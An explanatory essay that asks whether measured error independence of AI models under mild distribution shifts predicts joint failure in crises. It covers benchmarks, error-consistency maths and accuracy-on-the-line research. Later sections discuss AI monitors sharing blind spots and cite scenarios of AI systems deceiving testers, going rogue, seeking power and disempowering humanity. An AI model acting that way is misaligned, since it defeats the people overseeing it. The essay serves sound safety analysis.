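# Do tests on mild distribution shifts tell us whether AI models will fail together in novel, high-stakes situations?

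## What mild-shift tests measure and what is inferred from them

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers run a trained model on test cases from a new source and count its mistakes. If they run several models on the same cases, they can also see whether the models make mistakes on the same ones.

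Shared mistakes matter because developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use "AI oversight" to mean having language models (systems that produce text) grade other models' answers and label data for their training. Safety researchers also layer several protections so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of this "defence in depth" depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, from King's College London, goes further and proposes relying on a diverse population of AI systems to balance and correct one another. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* similarly argues that collusion gets harder as the actors and their roles become more diverse. Collusion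 is a narrower worry than shared mistakes, though, because two systems with the same blind spot will miss the same danger without any coordination.

If tests show that several AI systems rarely fail on the same cases, does that justify expecting them not to fail together in a crisis? A crisis here means a novel, high-stakes situation, one that is new in kind, strategically chosen or unprecedented, where errors are costly and no shared data settles the right answer. The tests mostly cover much milder situations.

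### Three mild shifts

The mildest shift comes from collecting a test set a second time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections by following the original recipes. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo site, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform, giving them the original labelling instructions. They then sampled 10,000 of the pictures that passed to make ImageNetV2. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, with 2,000 images (CIFAR-10.1). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, probably because the new pictures were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest ImageNet candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. They fairly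 call this a "benign environment", since nobody was trying to make the test difficult.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a higher-stakes shift, between hospitals. It collects ten datasets in which the source of the data changes as it does in real use. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, tests whether a model can detect tumour in small patches from slides of lymph-node tissue, taken at five hospitals. Developers train the model on patches from some hospitals and test it on patches from another. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and photograph the tissue, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The change of hospital lowers average accuracy from 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals (in distribution) to 70.3% at the new one. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%.

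The third example, iWildCam-WILDS, contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The model must identify which of 182 animal species is in each photograph, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. Angle, lighting, background, vegetation and the mix of animals all vary from camera to camera. Koh and colleagues score models with macro F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The score drops from 47 on cameras used in training to 31 on new cameras.

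These shifts are mild in the sense that the task, the list of possible answers and the way of judging an answer all stay the same, though a loss of 23 points on tumour slides isn't small. "Tumour" means the same thing at the new hospital, and a pathologist can still identify one. Miller and colleagues found near-linear relations between accuracy before and after many such shifts. Even when they compared benchmarks from quite different sources, they chose pairs with compatible labels.

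This is partly by design. Koh and colleagues say that training and test sources are typically similar because the problem would otherwise be intractable. They also say that a useful benchmark has to be solvable, since no model can be expected to generalise to arbitrary shifts. They kept only the shifts that hurt performance substantially. The collection therefore leaves out both harmless shifts and those too severe for a model to handle, so it is not a random sample of the shifts that might occur in the world.

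### What novelty takes away

A situation can be novel in at least three ways, and each one removes a different support that the tests above rely on.

If a situation is new in kind, the existing set of labels no longer works. When a camera trap photographs an animal outside the 182 listed species, every available label is wrong, and the score no longer shows which model is closer to being useful. The problem is harder when experts themselves have no settled answer. Researchers can still record the models' outputs, but they have no agreed answers to score them against.

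A failure rate measured on randomly sampled cases doesn't tell us how often models will fail when an opponent chooses the cases. Recht and colleagues could attach a margin of about one percentage point to accuracies on their 10,000 images because they had sampled those images at random from a pool. The margin covers only sampling error, which they distinguish from two other possible causes of a gap between old and new scores: developers tuning models to the old test set, and systematic differences between the two sources. If two tumour classifiers both fail on one patch in 200, that figure can be correct for randomly chosen patches, but an opponent who can find the patches that defeat both will submit nothing else, and the classifiers will fail together every time.

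A failure rate is measured by counting failures across many comparable cases, so it can't be measured directly for an unprecedented situation. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives an example called the "King Lear problem". People want to know whether an AI system that behaves well while humans are in control would still behave well if it had the chance to take control, but they can't test this cleanly. Any failure rate they use must come from a reference class, a set of other cases that somebody judges similar enough.

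These features can occur separately. An attacker can select ordinary tumour slides, and an accident can be unprecedented without anyone having planned it. But a crisis may well have all of them at once, as when an intelligent opponent uses an uncatalogued method for the first time.

### Agreement, chance and error dependence

Agreement and error dependence are easy to confuse. Agreement is the share of cases in which two models give the same output, right or wrong. Anyone can compute it without knowing the right answers, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) stresses. Error dependence is how much more often models fail together than they would by chance, given their separate error rates. Computing it requires an answer key, so in a situation that is new in kind, researchers can measure agreement but not error dependence. Models with low error dependence on a particular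 set of test cases have shown measured independence on those cases.

The chance level takes one line of algebra. Let one model have accuracy a and the other accuracy b, and suppose that their errors are independent. Both are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so the share of cases on which they are either both right or both wrong, their agreement on correctness, should be

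ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. If two models with that accuracy made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of images (0.756 × 0.756 + 0.244 × 0.244). Across all 2,145 pairs, the average expected under independence was 62%, and the observed average was 85%.

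If two models have accuracies a and b, and are both right or both wrong on a share c of cases, then both are wrong on (1 + c − a − b)/2 of cases. Two models at 75.6% accuracy with c at 0.85 would fail together on about 17% of images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the other would also be wrong about 69% of the time, compared with its overall error rate of 24%.

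Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turn the comparison into a single number, which they call error consistency and write as κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The subtraction corrects for chance. A κ of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. The two averages from Mania and colleagues give a κ of about 0.6.

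Without this correction, agreement can mislead badly and even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the accuracy of two tumour classifiers falls from 93% to 70% in a new hospital, roughly as in Camelyon17-WILDS. Because there are only two possible answers, the classifiers agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose also that their errors are independent before the shift, and that they agree on 80% of patches after it.

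| | In distribution | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 93% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Agreement observed | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| κ | 0 | 0.52 |
| Both wrong, expected by chance | 0.5% | 9% |
| Both wrong, observed | 0.5% | 20% |

Joint failures have risen from one patch in 200 to one in five, which is more than twice the chance rate, even though agreement has fallen. Most of the original agreement consisted of shared correct answers, and the shift eliminated many of those while creating new shared errors. Someone who tracked only agreement might wrongly conclude that the models had become more diverse.

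On tasks with more than two possible answers, κ treats two different wrong answers as a match, so, as Goel and colleagues note, two models that were always wrong in different ways would count as perfectly consistent. Their own measure compares the models' answers and the probabilities the models assign to them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, a public record of language-model test results, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give a third. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

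When models vote on an answer, it matters how often the ones that are wrong choose the same option, because a wrong answer is more likely to win if the wrong votes aren't split. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.

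Forecasts need another measure because a probability can be wrong by any amount. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) correlates the errors of models from three developers over 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives for human forecasters. A κ of 0.6, a 60% rate of identical wrong answers and an error correlation of 0.77 all indicate dependence, but they are on different scales and so are not interchangeable.

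### Two inferences from the same tests

People draw two conclusions from such measurements. One is that if models fail independently in the tests, using several together is safer than relying on one. For example, if three monitors each miss a danger one time in ten and their misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they miss the same dangers, the figure is one in ten. The hundredfold gain depends on the misses being independent in a novel, high-stakes situation, but the tests measured independence only under mild shifts.

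Even on ordinary questions, the gain from a second model's check can vanish, because a checker with the same weaknesses can miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, and some of the effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point formally. It considers a model that is more likely to adopt a wrong answer from another source the more it already favours that answer. Among sources with equal error rates, the most harmful to that model is the one whose errors match its favourite wrong answer.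 A source's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful its second opinion is.

The other inference is that models with similar errors on tests will also fail together elsewhere. Goel and colleagues find that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, and they take this to indicate a risk of common blind spots in AI oversight. Kim and colleagues likewise find that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when the developers and architectures differ. Both groups used questions with an answer key or, in place of a key, human ratings. Their data support little more than the risk Goel and colleagues describe. A high correlation on exam questions shows that the models share weaknesses on those questions, but not that they will fail together elsewhere. It also doesn't establish that they work alike internally. Geirhos and colleagues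 regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

If low error dependence on tumour slides can't show that models will fail independently in a crisis, because a crisis has different labels, chosen cases or no precedent, then for the same reasons high error dependence on exam questions can't show that they will fail together. Either inference needs a reason to think that part of the test result, whether the measured value or whatever produced it, carries over to the new situation. The two possible mistakes have different consequences. Wrongly relying on independence can leave nobody watching, while wrongly assuming common failure mostly costs money for extra safeguards. That is a good reason to act cautiously, but it isn't evidence about what the models will do.

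## The case for extrapolating from mild shifts

The best reason to expect test results to carry over is that researchers can often use a model's accuracy on familiar data to predict its accuracy on mildly changed data to within one or two percentage points. None of the researchers who found this pattern claim that it extends to crises, but it has held for re-collected photographs, artificial fog and satellite pictures from later years. A pattern that holds across such different changes probably reflects something general about how models learn, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks it stops at some point.

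### Accuracy before and after a shift

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, varying their design, training procedure and amount of training data. They tested each model on new cases from the source of its training data and on cases from a changed source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many pairs of sources, the points fell very close to a straight line, a pattern they named accuracy-on-the-line.

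The lines are straightest after a probit transform, which converts each percentage to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, making the step from 98% to 99% larger than the step from 50% to 51%. Without the transform, a line would eventually have to bend, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. It was 0.995 for 1,060 models on the re-collected CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite pictures taken years after the training pictures. It was still 0.991 on CINIC-10, which has the same labels as CIFAR-10 but uses pictures from ImageNet.

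Almost nothing that Miller and colleagues varied moved a model off its line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 lowered a model's accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the line. Earlier theoretical guarantees were much weaker. They only limit the gap between a model's two accuracies by some measure of distance between the two data sources, so two models with the same accuracy on the original test set could still have very different accuracies on the new one.

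There were exceptions. On the camera-trap photographs, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a separate line, so different training data can produce a different line. Some shifts, including the change of hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, gave no usable line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative.

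### Agreement follows the same lines

Accuracy describes a single model, so studying shared failure requires a measure that compares models, such as how often they agree. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks before and after a shift, using more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of independently trained networks. Where accuracy after the shift was linearly related to accuracy before it, agreement was too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. They call this agreement-on-the-line. Their main results include six shifts where it holds: three re-collected test sets, two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog or snow, and the satellite pictures (FMoW-WILDS).

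| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Intercept | R² | Agreement: slope | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C Fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10C Snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
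| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |

Only on CIFAR-10.2 was the difference between the two slopes statistically significant.

For example, suppose two networks agree on 85% of the original ImageNet pictures. The probit of 0.85 is 1.036. Multiplying by the agreement slope for ImageNetV2 and adding the intercept gives 1.036 × 0.972 − 0.274 = 0.733. Converting that back to a percentage gives a predicted agreement of 76.8% on the ImageNetV2 pictures.

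Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can check whether the models' agreements fall on a line as soon as a new batch of satellite pictures arrives. If they do, the analyst can use that line in place of the unknown accuracy line. For a network with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts 76.8% accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with 74.9% from the accuracy line. Across eight shifts where the lines held, a refined version of this method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Where the lines didn't hold, the error was about 5 points, but the analyst would have known not to trust the estimate because the agreements were scattered.

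Someone facing a new kind of situation could in principle run the same check if they had enough inputs to run the models on. But Baek and colleagues needed benchmarks with correct answers to confirm that an agreement line comes with an accuracy line, and they explicitly don't claim that this always holds.

Past shifts may justify expecting a line, but researchers still have to find its position from the new inputs. Going by the accuracy lines in the table, a CIFAR-10 model with 95% accuracy should fall to about 87% in artificial fog and 83% in artificial snow. Accuracy follows a line closely under both shifts, yet somebody who had tested only in fog would have been too optimistic about snow.

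### From agreement to joint failure

Baek and colleagues didn't calculate how often networks fail together, but their lines narrow it down. Suppose two models each have accuracy a and agree on a share g of cases. The share on which both are wrong must lie between

(1 + g − 2a)/2 and 1 + g − 2a.

With accuracy and agreement both at 85%, the models fail together on between 7.5% and 15% of the original pictures. The lower figure applies if they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the higher one if they never do. After the shift to ImageNetV2, accuracy is 75% and agreement is 77%, so the range becomes about 13% to 25%. It stops at 25% because joint failures can't exceed either model's own error rate. If the models' errors were independent, they would fail together on only 6% of the ImageNetV2 pictures.

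Under this mild shift, the lines imply that two such models would still fail together at least twice as often as chance. Using the agreement line for accuracy as well, which requires no new labels, gives about 12% to 23%. This is a stronger argument for extrapolating error dependence than accuracy lines alone, because it concerns common failure itself, but it assumes that both lines hold.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, had already found a simpler relation between copies of one network. They trained two copies on the same data, varying only something random, such as the starting values or the order of the examples. The copies disagreed on roughly the same share of test cases as each got wrong. This is surprising because the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero, if the copies made identical mistakes, to twice the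 error rate, if their mistakes never overlapped. The relation roughly held even for networks that were trained on only 2,000 pictures and were wrong more than half the time. By the algebra above, it means that at least half of each copy's mistakes are on cases the other copy also gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the relation holds, on average over training runs, wherever the copies taken together are well calibrated. Suppose many trained copies vote on each picture. If they are well calibrated, then among the pictures where 70% vote "cat" and 30% vote "dog", 70% are cats and 30% are dogs. A copy picked at random is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of those pictures. By the same calculation, two copies picked at random agree on 58% of them, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

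The proof also applies to shifted data, as long as calibration holds there. Jiang and colleagues tested the result on PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches that share seven labels. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of training and test styles. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

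In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that using this result on new data is circular. The gap between disagreement and error can't exceed the calibration error, but measuring the calibration error requires labels from the new data, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, so the guarantee is weakest on unfamiliar cases, where an estimate of error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

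Disagreement can still be useful without calibration, at least for comparing models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that agreement still ranks models nearly correctly by accuracy on two shifted datasets where calibration fails, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. But a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best model is wrong. When Baek and colleagues used raw disagreement to estimate error, the estimates were off by 2.6 to 9 points on the same eight shifts where their own method did well.

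More recent methods haven't removed the difficulty. In tests reported in *ALSA* (2025), rival methods for estimating accuracy without labels had errors above 10% on at least one dataset. The new method's errors stayed below that, but the paper accepts that no method can be guaranteed to work under all conditions. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that these methods fail because they rely only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions become biased under a shift. It proposes using a second, broadly trained model for guidance. That should help if the second model doesn't share the bias, but we can't assume this when the question is whether models fail together.

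### Larger models and language models

Most of the networks in these studies learned one task from scratch. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to a task with a little further training (fine-tuning). Models fine-tuned from the same base might keep most of its mistakes.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether agreement lines match accuracy lines for the image model CLIP and several language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of each base model, varying one of three things: the random starting values of the final layer, the order of the training examples, or the random tenth of the training data used. Only varying the starting values reliably made the lines match.

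With the other two methods, the copies agreed on the new data almost as much as before, even though their accuracy had fallen. They were increasingly wrong together, so their agreement would have overstated their accuracy. For CLIP on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy estimates were off by about 15% of the true accuracy with random starting values, and by 36% or 37% with the other methods. According to the paper, the label-free method needs errors that are sufficiently decorrelated. It can therefore fail for closely related models, which are the most likely to fail together.

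The results for separately trained base models support extrapolation more strongly. Language models pretrained on different text datasets still fell on shared accuracy and agreement lines after fine-tuning, in both question answering and text classification.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found similar regularity in language models without fine-tuning. They measured loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct text or answer. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), they compared loss on general text with loss on tests of knowledge and common sense. The two losses were related by smooth curves called shifted power laws, even on a science test where one family of models never beat random guessing.

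Replacing the usual transformer design with Mamba, which works differently inside, barely moved the curve. Changing the training text moved it substantially, and removing duplicates from one text collection shifted it slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform about equally well on the tests. This is good evidence that the regularity extends beyond image classifiers from 2021. But a curve measured on models trained on one kind of data may not fit models trained on another. Models can also perform equally well on average while making different mistakes, so the curves don't show whether their errors are dependent.

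*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on many kinds of shifted data. A simple correlation between scores on two shifted tests may therefore mostly reflect that some models are better than others, so the paper removes the effect of familiar-data performance before calculating the correlation. Similarly, a line drawn through very weak and very strong models can look impressive without showing whether two equally good models respond alike to something new.

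*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two changes to a set of mathematics problems. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the problem. The researchers predicted performance on the altered problems with a standard statistical method that corrects for observable differences. The predictions were too optimistic in both cases, and more so when the logic had changed. This happened even though both sets still have definite correct answers, which makes them less unfamiliar than a crisis. The paper also gives a worst-case bound that allows for unobserved differences. This bound can cover the true result, but only if somebody chooses a plausible strength for those differences.

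### Why the lines might exist

A pattern is safer to extrapolate when there is an explanation for it, because the explanation should show where it stops. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, offer one for accuracy lines. They start from the excess similarity that Mania and colleagues had measured among ImageNet models. (Language models show something comparable in nearly every pair that Kim and colleagues compared.)

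Mania and Sra turn this similarity into an assumption about dominance. A stronger model dominates a weaker one if it gets right every case that the weaker one gets right. Real models come fairly close to this. Among the ImageNet models, the share of cases that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong was always below 9%, and for 76% of pairs it was below 5%. For two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% and independent errors, it would be 12%.

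Their other assumption is that the old and new data are close, in a specific sense. For any three models there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Mania and Sra leave out the two where all three models are right or all three are wrong, because a change in either of these moves all three accuracies by the same amount. Each of the other six patterns has some probability p on the old data, and its probability on the new data must lie between

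(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂.

The δ terms allow existing patterns to become proportionally rarer or more common. The ν terms allow a further fixed amount of change, and ν₂ is especially important because it allows patterns that never occurred before.

Now take three models with old accuracies μ₁ < μ₂ < μ₃, each dominating the ones below it. Plot their old and new accuracies and draw a line through the weakest and the strongest. Mania and Sra prove that the middle model's vertical distance r from that line satisfies

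r ≤ ((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) × 2(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(μ₃ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁)) × ν₂.

Mania and Sra estimate δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. For models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the three parts of the bound are 0.0345, 0.008 and 0.012, so the middle model can be at most about 5.5 percentage points off the line. Real models don't dominate each other perfectly, and when Mania and Sra allow exceptions in up to 5% of cases, the limit rises to 8.4 points.

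If ν₂ were instead 0.2, patterns absent from the old data could each make up a fifth of the new data, and the bound would be 0.0345 + 0.2 + 0.3, or about 0.53. The theorem would then constrain almost nothing, since a model predicted to score 50% could score anywhere from 0% to 100%. A new kind of situation could easily produce a shift this large, for example by making the weaker model's methods work where the stronger model's fail.

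The guarantee can be loose even for mild shifts. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Mania and Sra need δ₂ = 1.7 and ν₂ = 0.02 to cover every pattern, which gives a limit of about 13 points for the same three accuracies. The observed fit is far better than this limit, so either the worst case rarely occurs or something else also keeps the models close to the trend. An optimist can fairly say that the regularity extends further than its best explanation guarantees, but we can't use that explanation to work out how much further.

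The proof needs both assumptions. Mania and Sra construct three models with perfect dominance on both old and new data, yet the middle one is 20 points off the line because the data changed too much. In another example, they keep the shift as small as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but give the models independent errors on the old data, and the middle model misses the line by 16 points. This matters for extrapolating measured independence because the theorem explains lines among models that already share most of their mistakes. If a stronger model fully dominates a weaker one, the weaker one fails wherever the stronger one does, so it can't catch the stronger model's errors. The theorem gives much less reason to expect a line among models chosen because their errors rarely overlap.

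The theorem is about accuracy, and even a perfect line is little evidence about joint failure. In the earlier example, the three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, each dominating the ones below it, so all three are wrong on 20% of the old cases. Suppose the new data differ only in that the share of cases every model gets right falls by 40 percentage points, and the share every model gets wrong rises by the same amount. The accuracies drop to 20%, 30% and 40%, which still lie exactly on a line, but joint failures triple to 60%. By Mania and Sra's definition, the two sets of data are as close as they can be, because the definition leaves out the two patterns that changed.

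The theorem also doesn't prove that models stay similar after a shift. It assumes they are similar on the old data, and its closeness condition limits how much that similarity can break down on the new data. The theorem doesn't cover large shifts, so finding no line after one wouldn't contradict it.

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from many sources, was the only model Mania and Sra knew of that did better on ImageNetV2 than the line predicted. They guess that it is not similar to the earlier models. They don't know why the earlier models are similar to each other, and ask whether the cause is the training data, the type of model or something else. Later work on agreement hasn't settled this. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that neither Jiang and colleagues nor Baek and colleagues give conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

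## The case against extrapolating from mild shifts

Sceptics can accept all of these findings and still object that the tests kept certain conditions fixed that a crisis would change. No single author makes the whole argument. Its five premises come partly from research on benchmarks and partly from writers on AI risk, who mostly ask whether AI systems will stay safe and only sometimes whether they will fail together.

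### Premise 1: A shift enters a benchmark only if people can still label it

Researchers need correct answers to score a model. They can build a benchmark from a new hospital's slides, because pathologists can label them, but not from situations in which nobody knows the right answer. Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because each one also needs known answers.

Such filters can have large effects. The drop in accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet almost disappeared when Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest pictures.

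Suppose people can label 95% of the cases two models are used on, and the models fail together on 1% of those. Because nobody can label the other 5%, the joint failure rate over all cases could be anywhere from 0.95%, if the models never fail together on the unlabelled cases, to 5.95%, if they always do. That range may be good enough for everyday use. But if a crisis consists entirely of cases like the unlabelled 5%, the joint failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

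The filter excludes fewer cases than it first appears to. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when it is first asked, but researchers can score the forecasts once the outcome is known, as in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The filter still excludes cases whose outcomes are never known, or become known too late to help. The premise also doesn't show that models behave differently on the excluded cases, only that nobody has scored the models on them.

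### Premise 2: Shared labels produce much of the agreement

If two tumour classifiers are each right on 93% of patches, they must both be right on at least 86%, because each is wrong on only 7%. Training on the same labels can therefore make models agree a great deal even if they have little else in common. This minimum level of agreement is not guaranteed where there are no labels to learn from.

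In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training and testing, so tests would show perfect agreement, but they differ in certain other cases. Carlsmith uses the example to argue against pessimism, because the concepts might still overlap in the cases that matter. Two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both still be trustworthy in an unusual real one. But the two concepts might also diverge in the cases that matter, and we can't tell from the tests which will happen.

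The premise explains shared right answers much better than shared wrong ones. A correct answer key can't explain why the models that Kim and colleagues compared chose the same wrong option so much more often than chance. The cause, which could be mistakes in their shared training text, may still operate where labels are unavailable. So the premise supports the claim that agreement is untested there, but not the claim that it will disappear.

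### Premise 3: Some situations allow no trial run

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith considers the first time AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, human safety depends on what the systems choose to do, and people may not survive to learn from a failure.

He distinguishes four versions. A single system might have this power, or several might have it if they coordinated. Many systems might also seek power separately, within a short or a long period, and disempower humanity without coordinating. The last two versions are closest to the question of common failure, because they require only that many systems go wrong at around the same time.

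Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of a trial run is worrying in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has no trial run at not being poisoned, but poison is extremely unlikely. Engineers sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by first working in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. The crux is whether safe tests of AI systems are similar enough to the dangerous situation.

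In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well machine learning already generalises. Image classifiers are reliable enough on most new photographs of cats, even though they can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool a person, which suggests that they recognise cats in a somewhat alien way. He suspects that following instructions in a new situation is a similar task, if the system isn't deceiving its testers. He also argues that anyone who treats strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of danger should treat good behaviour there as evidence of safety. The final step, to situations where the system has dangerous options, might be small if developers increase its abilities only while it has no such options and then test it thoroughly at the new level of ability.

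This is only limited reassurance. Carlsmith wants far higher standards of reliability for systems that could destroy the world than for image classifiers, and says we should be "trying extremely hard not to bet on" systems with alien motives. Even if tests were a random sample of the dangerous situations, 1,000 tests without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%.

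Part of his optimism also depends on systems not failing together. He expects that if some copies of an AI system go rogue on especially strange inputs, people will be able to use the vast majority of the other copies to deal with them. That works if the strange inputs reach only a few copies, but if a crisis puts every copy in the same strange situation, there may be no reliable ones left to help.

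The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that learning from earlier attempts helps but may not help enough. His main examples are space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but a vacuum chamber on Earth wouldn't have reproduced eleven months without gravity.

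His other example, the Viking 1 lander, is closer to the problem of layered safeguards. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio so that they could fix faults. In 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut off communications with the lander, so the engineers could not send another update to correct the mistake.

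In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, several readers say that both sides accept that people can learn something from safer systems, but disagree about how much. One points out that the post's arguments can't settle how much people can learn in the case of AI. Careful engineers sometimes learn too little, as with some space probes, and sometimes learn enough, as with the moon landing. The lack of a trial run justifies demanding better evidence, because a wrong extrapolation would do more harm, but it doesn't make failure more likely.

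### Premise 4: One shock can make many systems fail at once

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society that depends so heavily on automated systems that it could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many of them fail together. He expects such a failure to begin during a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems malfunction in response to a local shock. Their malfunctions make the shock worse, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in until they start to fail too.

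A test in ordinary times could miss this completely. Suppose that two monitors each miss 1% of dangers in ordinary times and 50% during a shock, that their misses are independent within each condition, and that one danger in 1,000 occurs during a shock. A test in ordinary times would correctly show that the monitors are independent and that both miss one danger in 10,000. But across all dangers, both miss about 3.5 in 10,000, and over 70% of those joint misses happen during shocks. The monitors fail together because the same event weakens both, even though neither affects the other.

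How bad this gets depends on timing. Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that all AI systems would independently seek power at exactly the same moment. If their attempts are six months apart, people may have time to contain the first before the next begins. The danger is greatest between these two cases, when a war or a breakdown of order gives many systems a reason to act within a few days, or when one system's attempt encourages others to join in.

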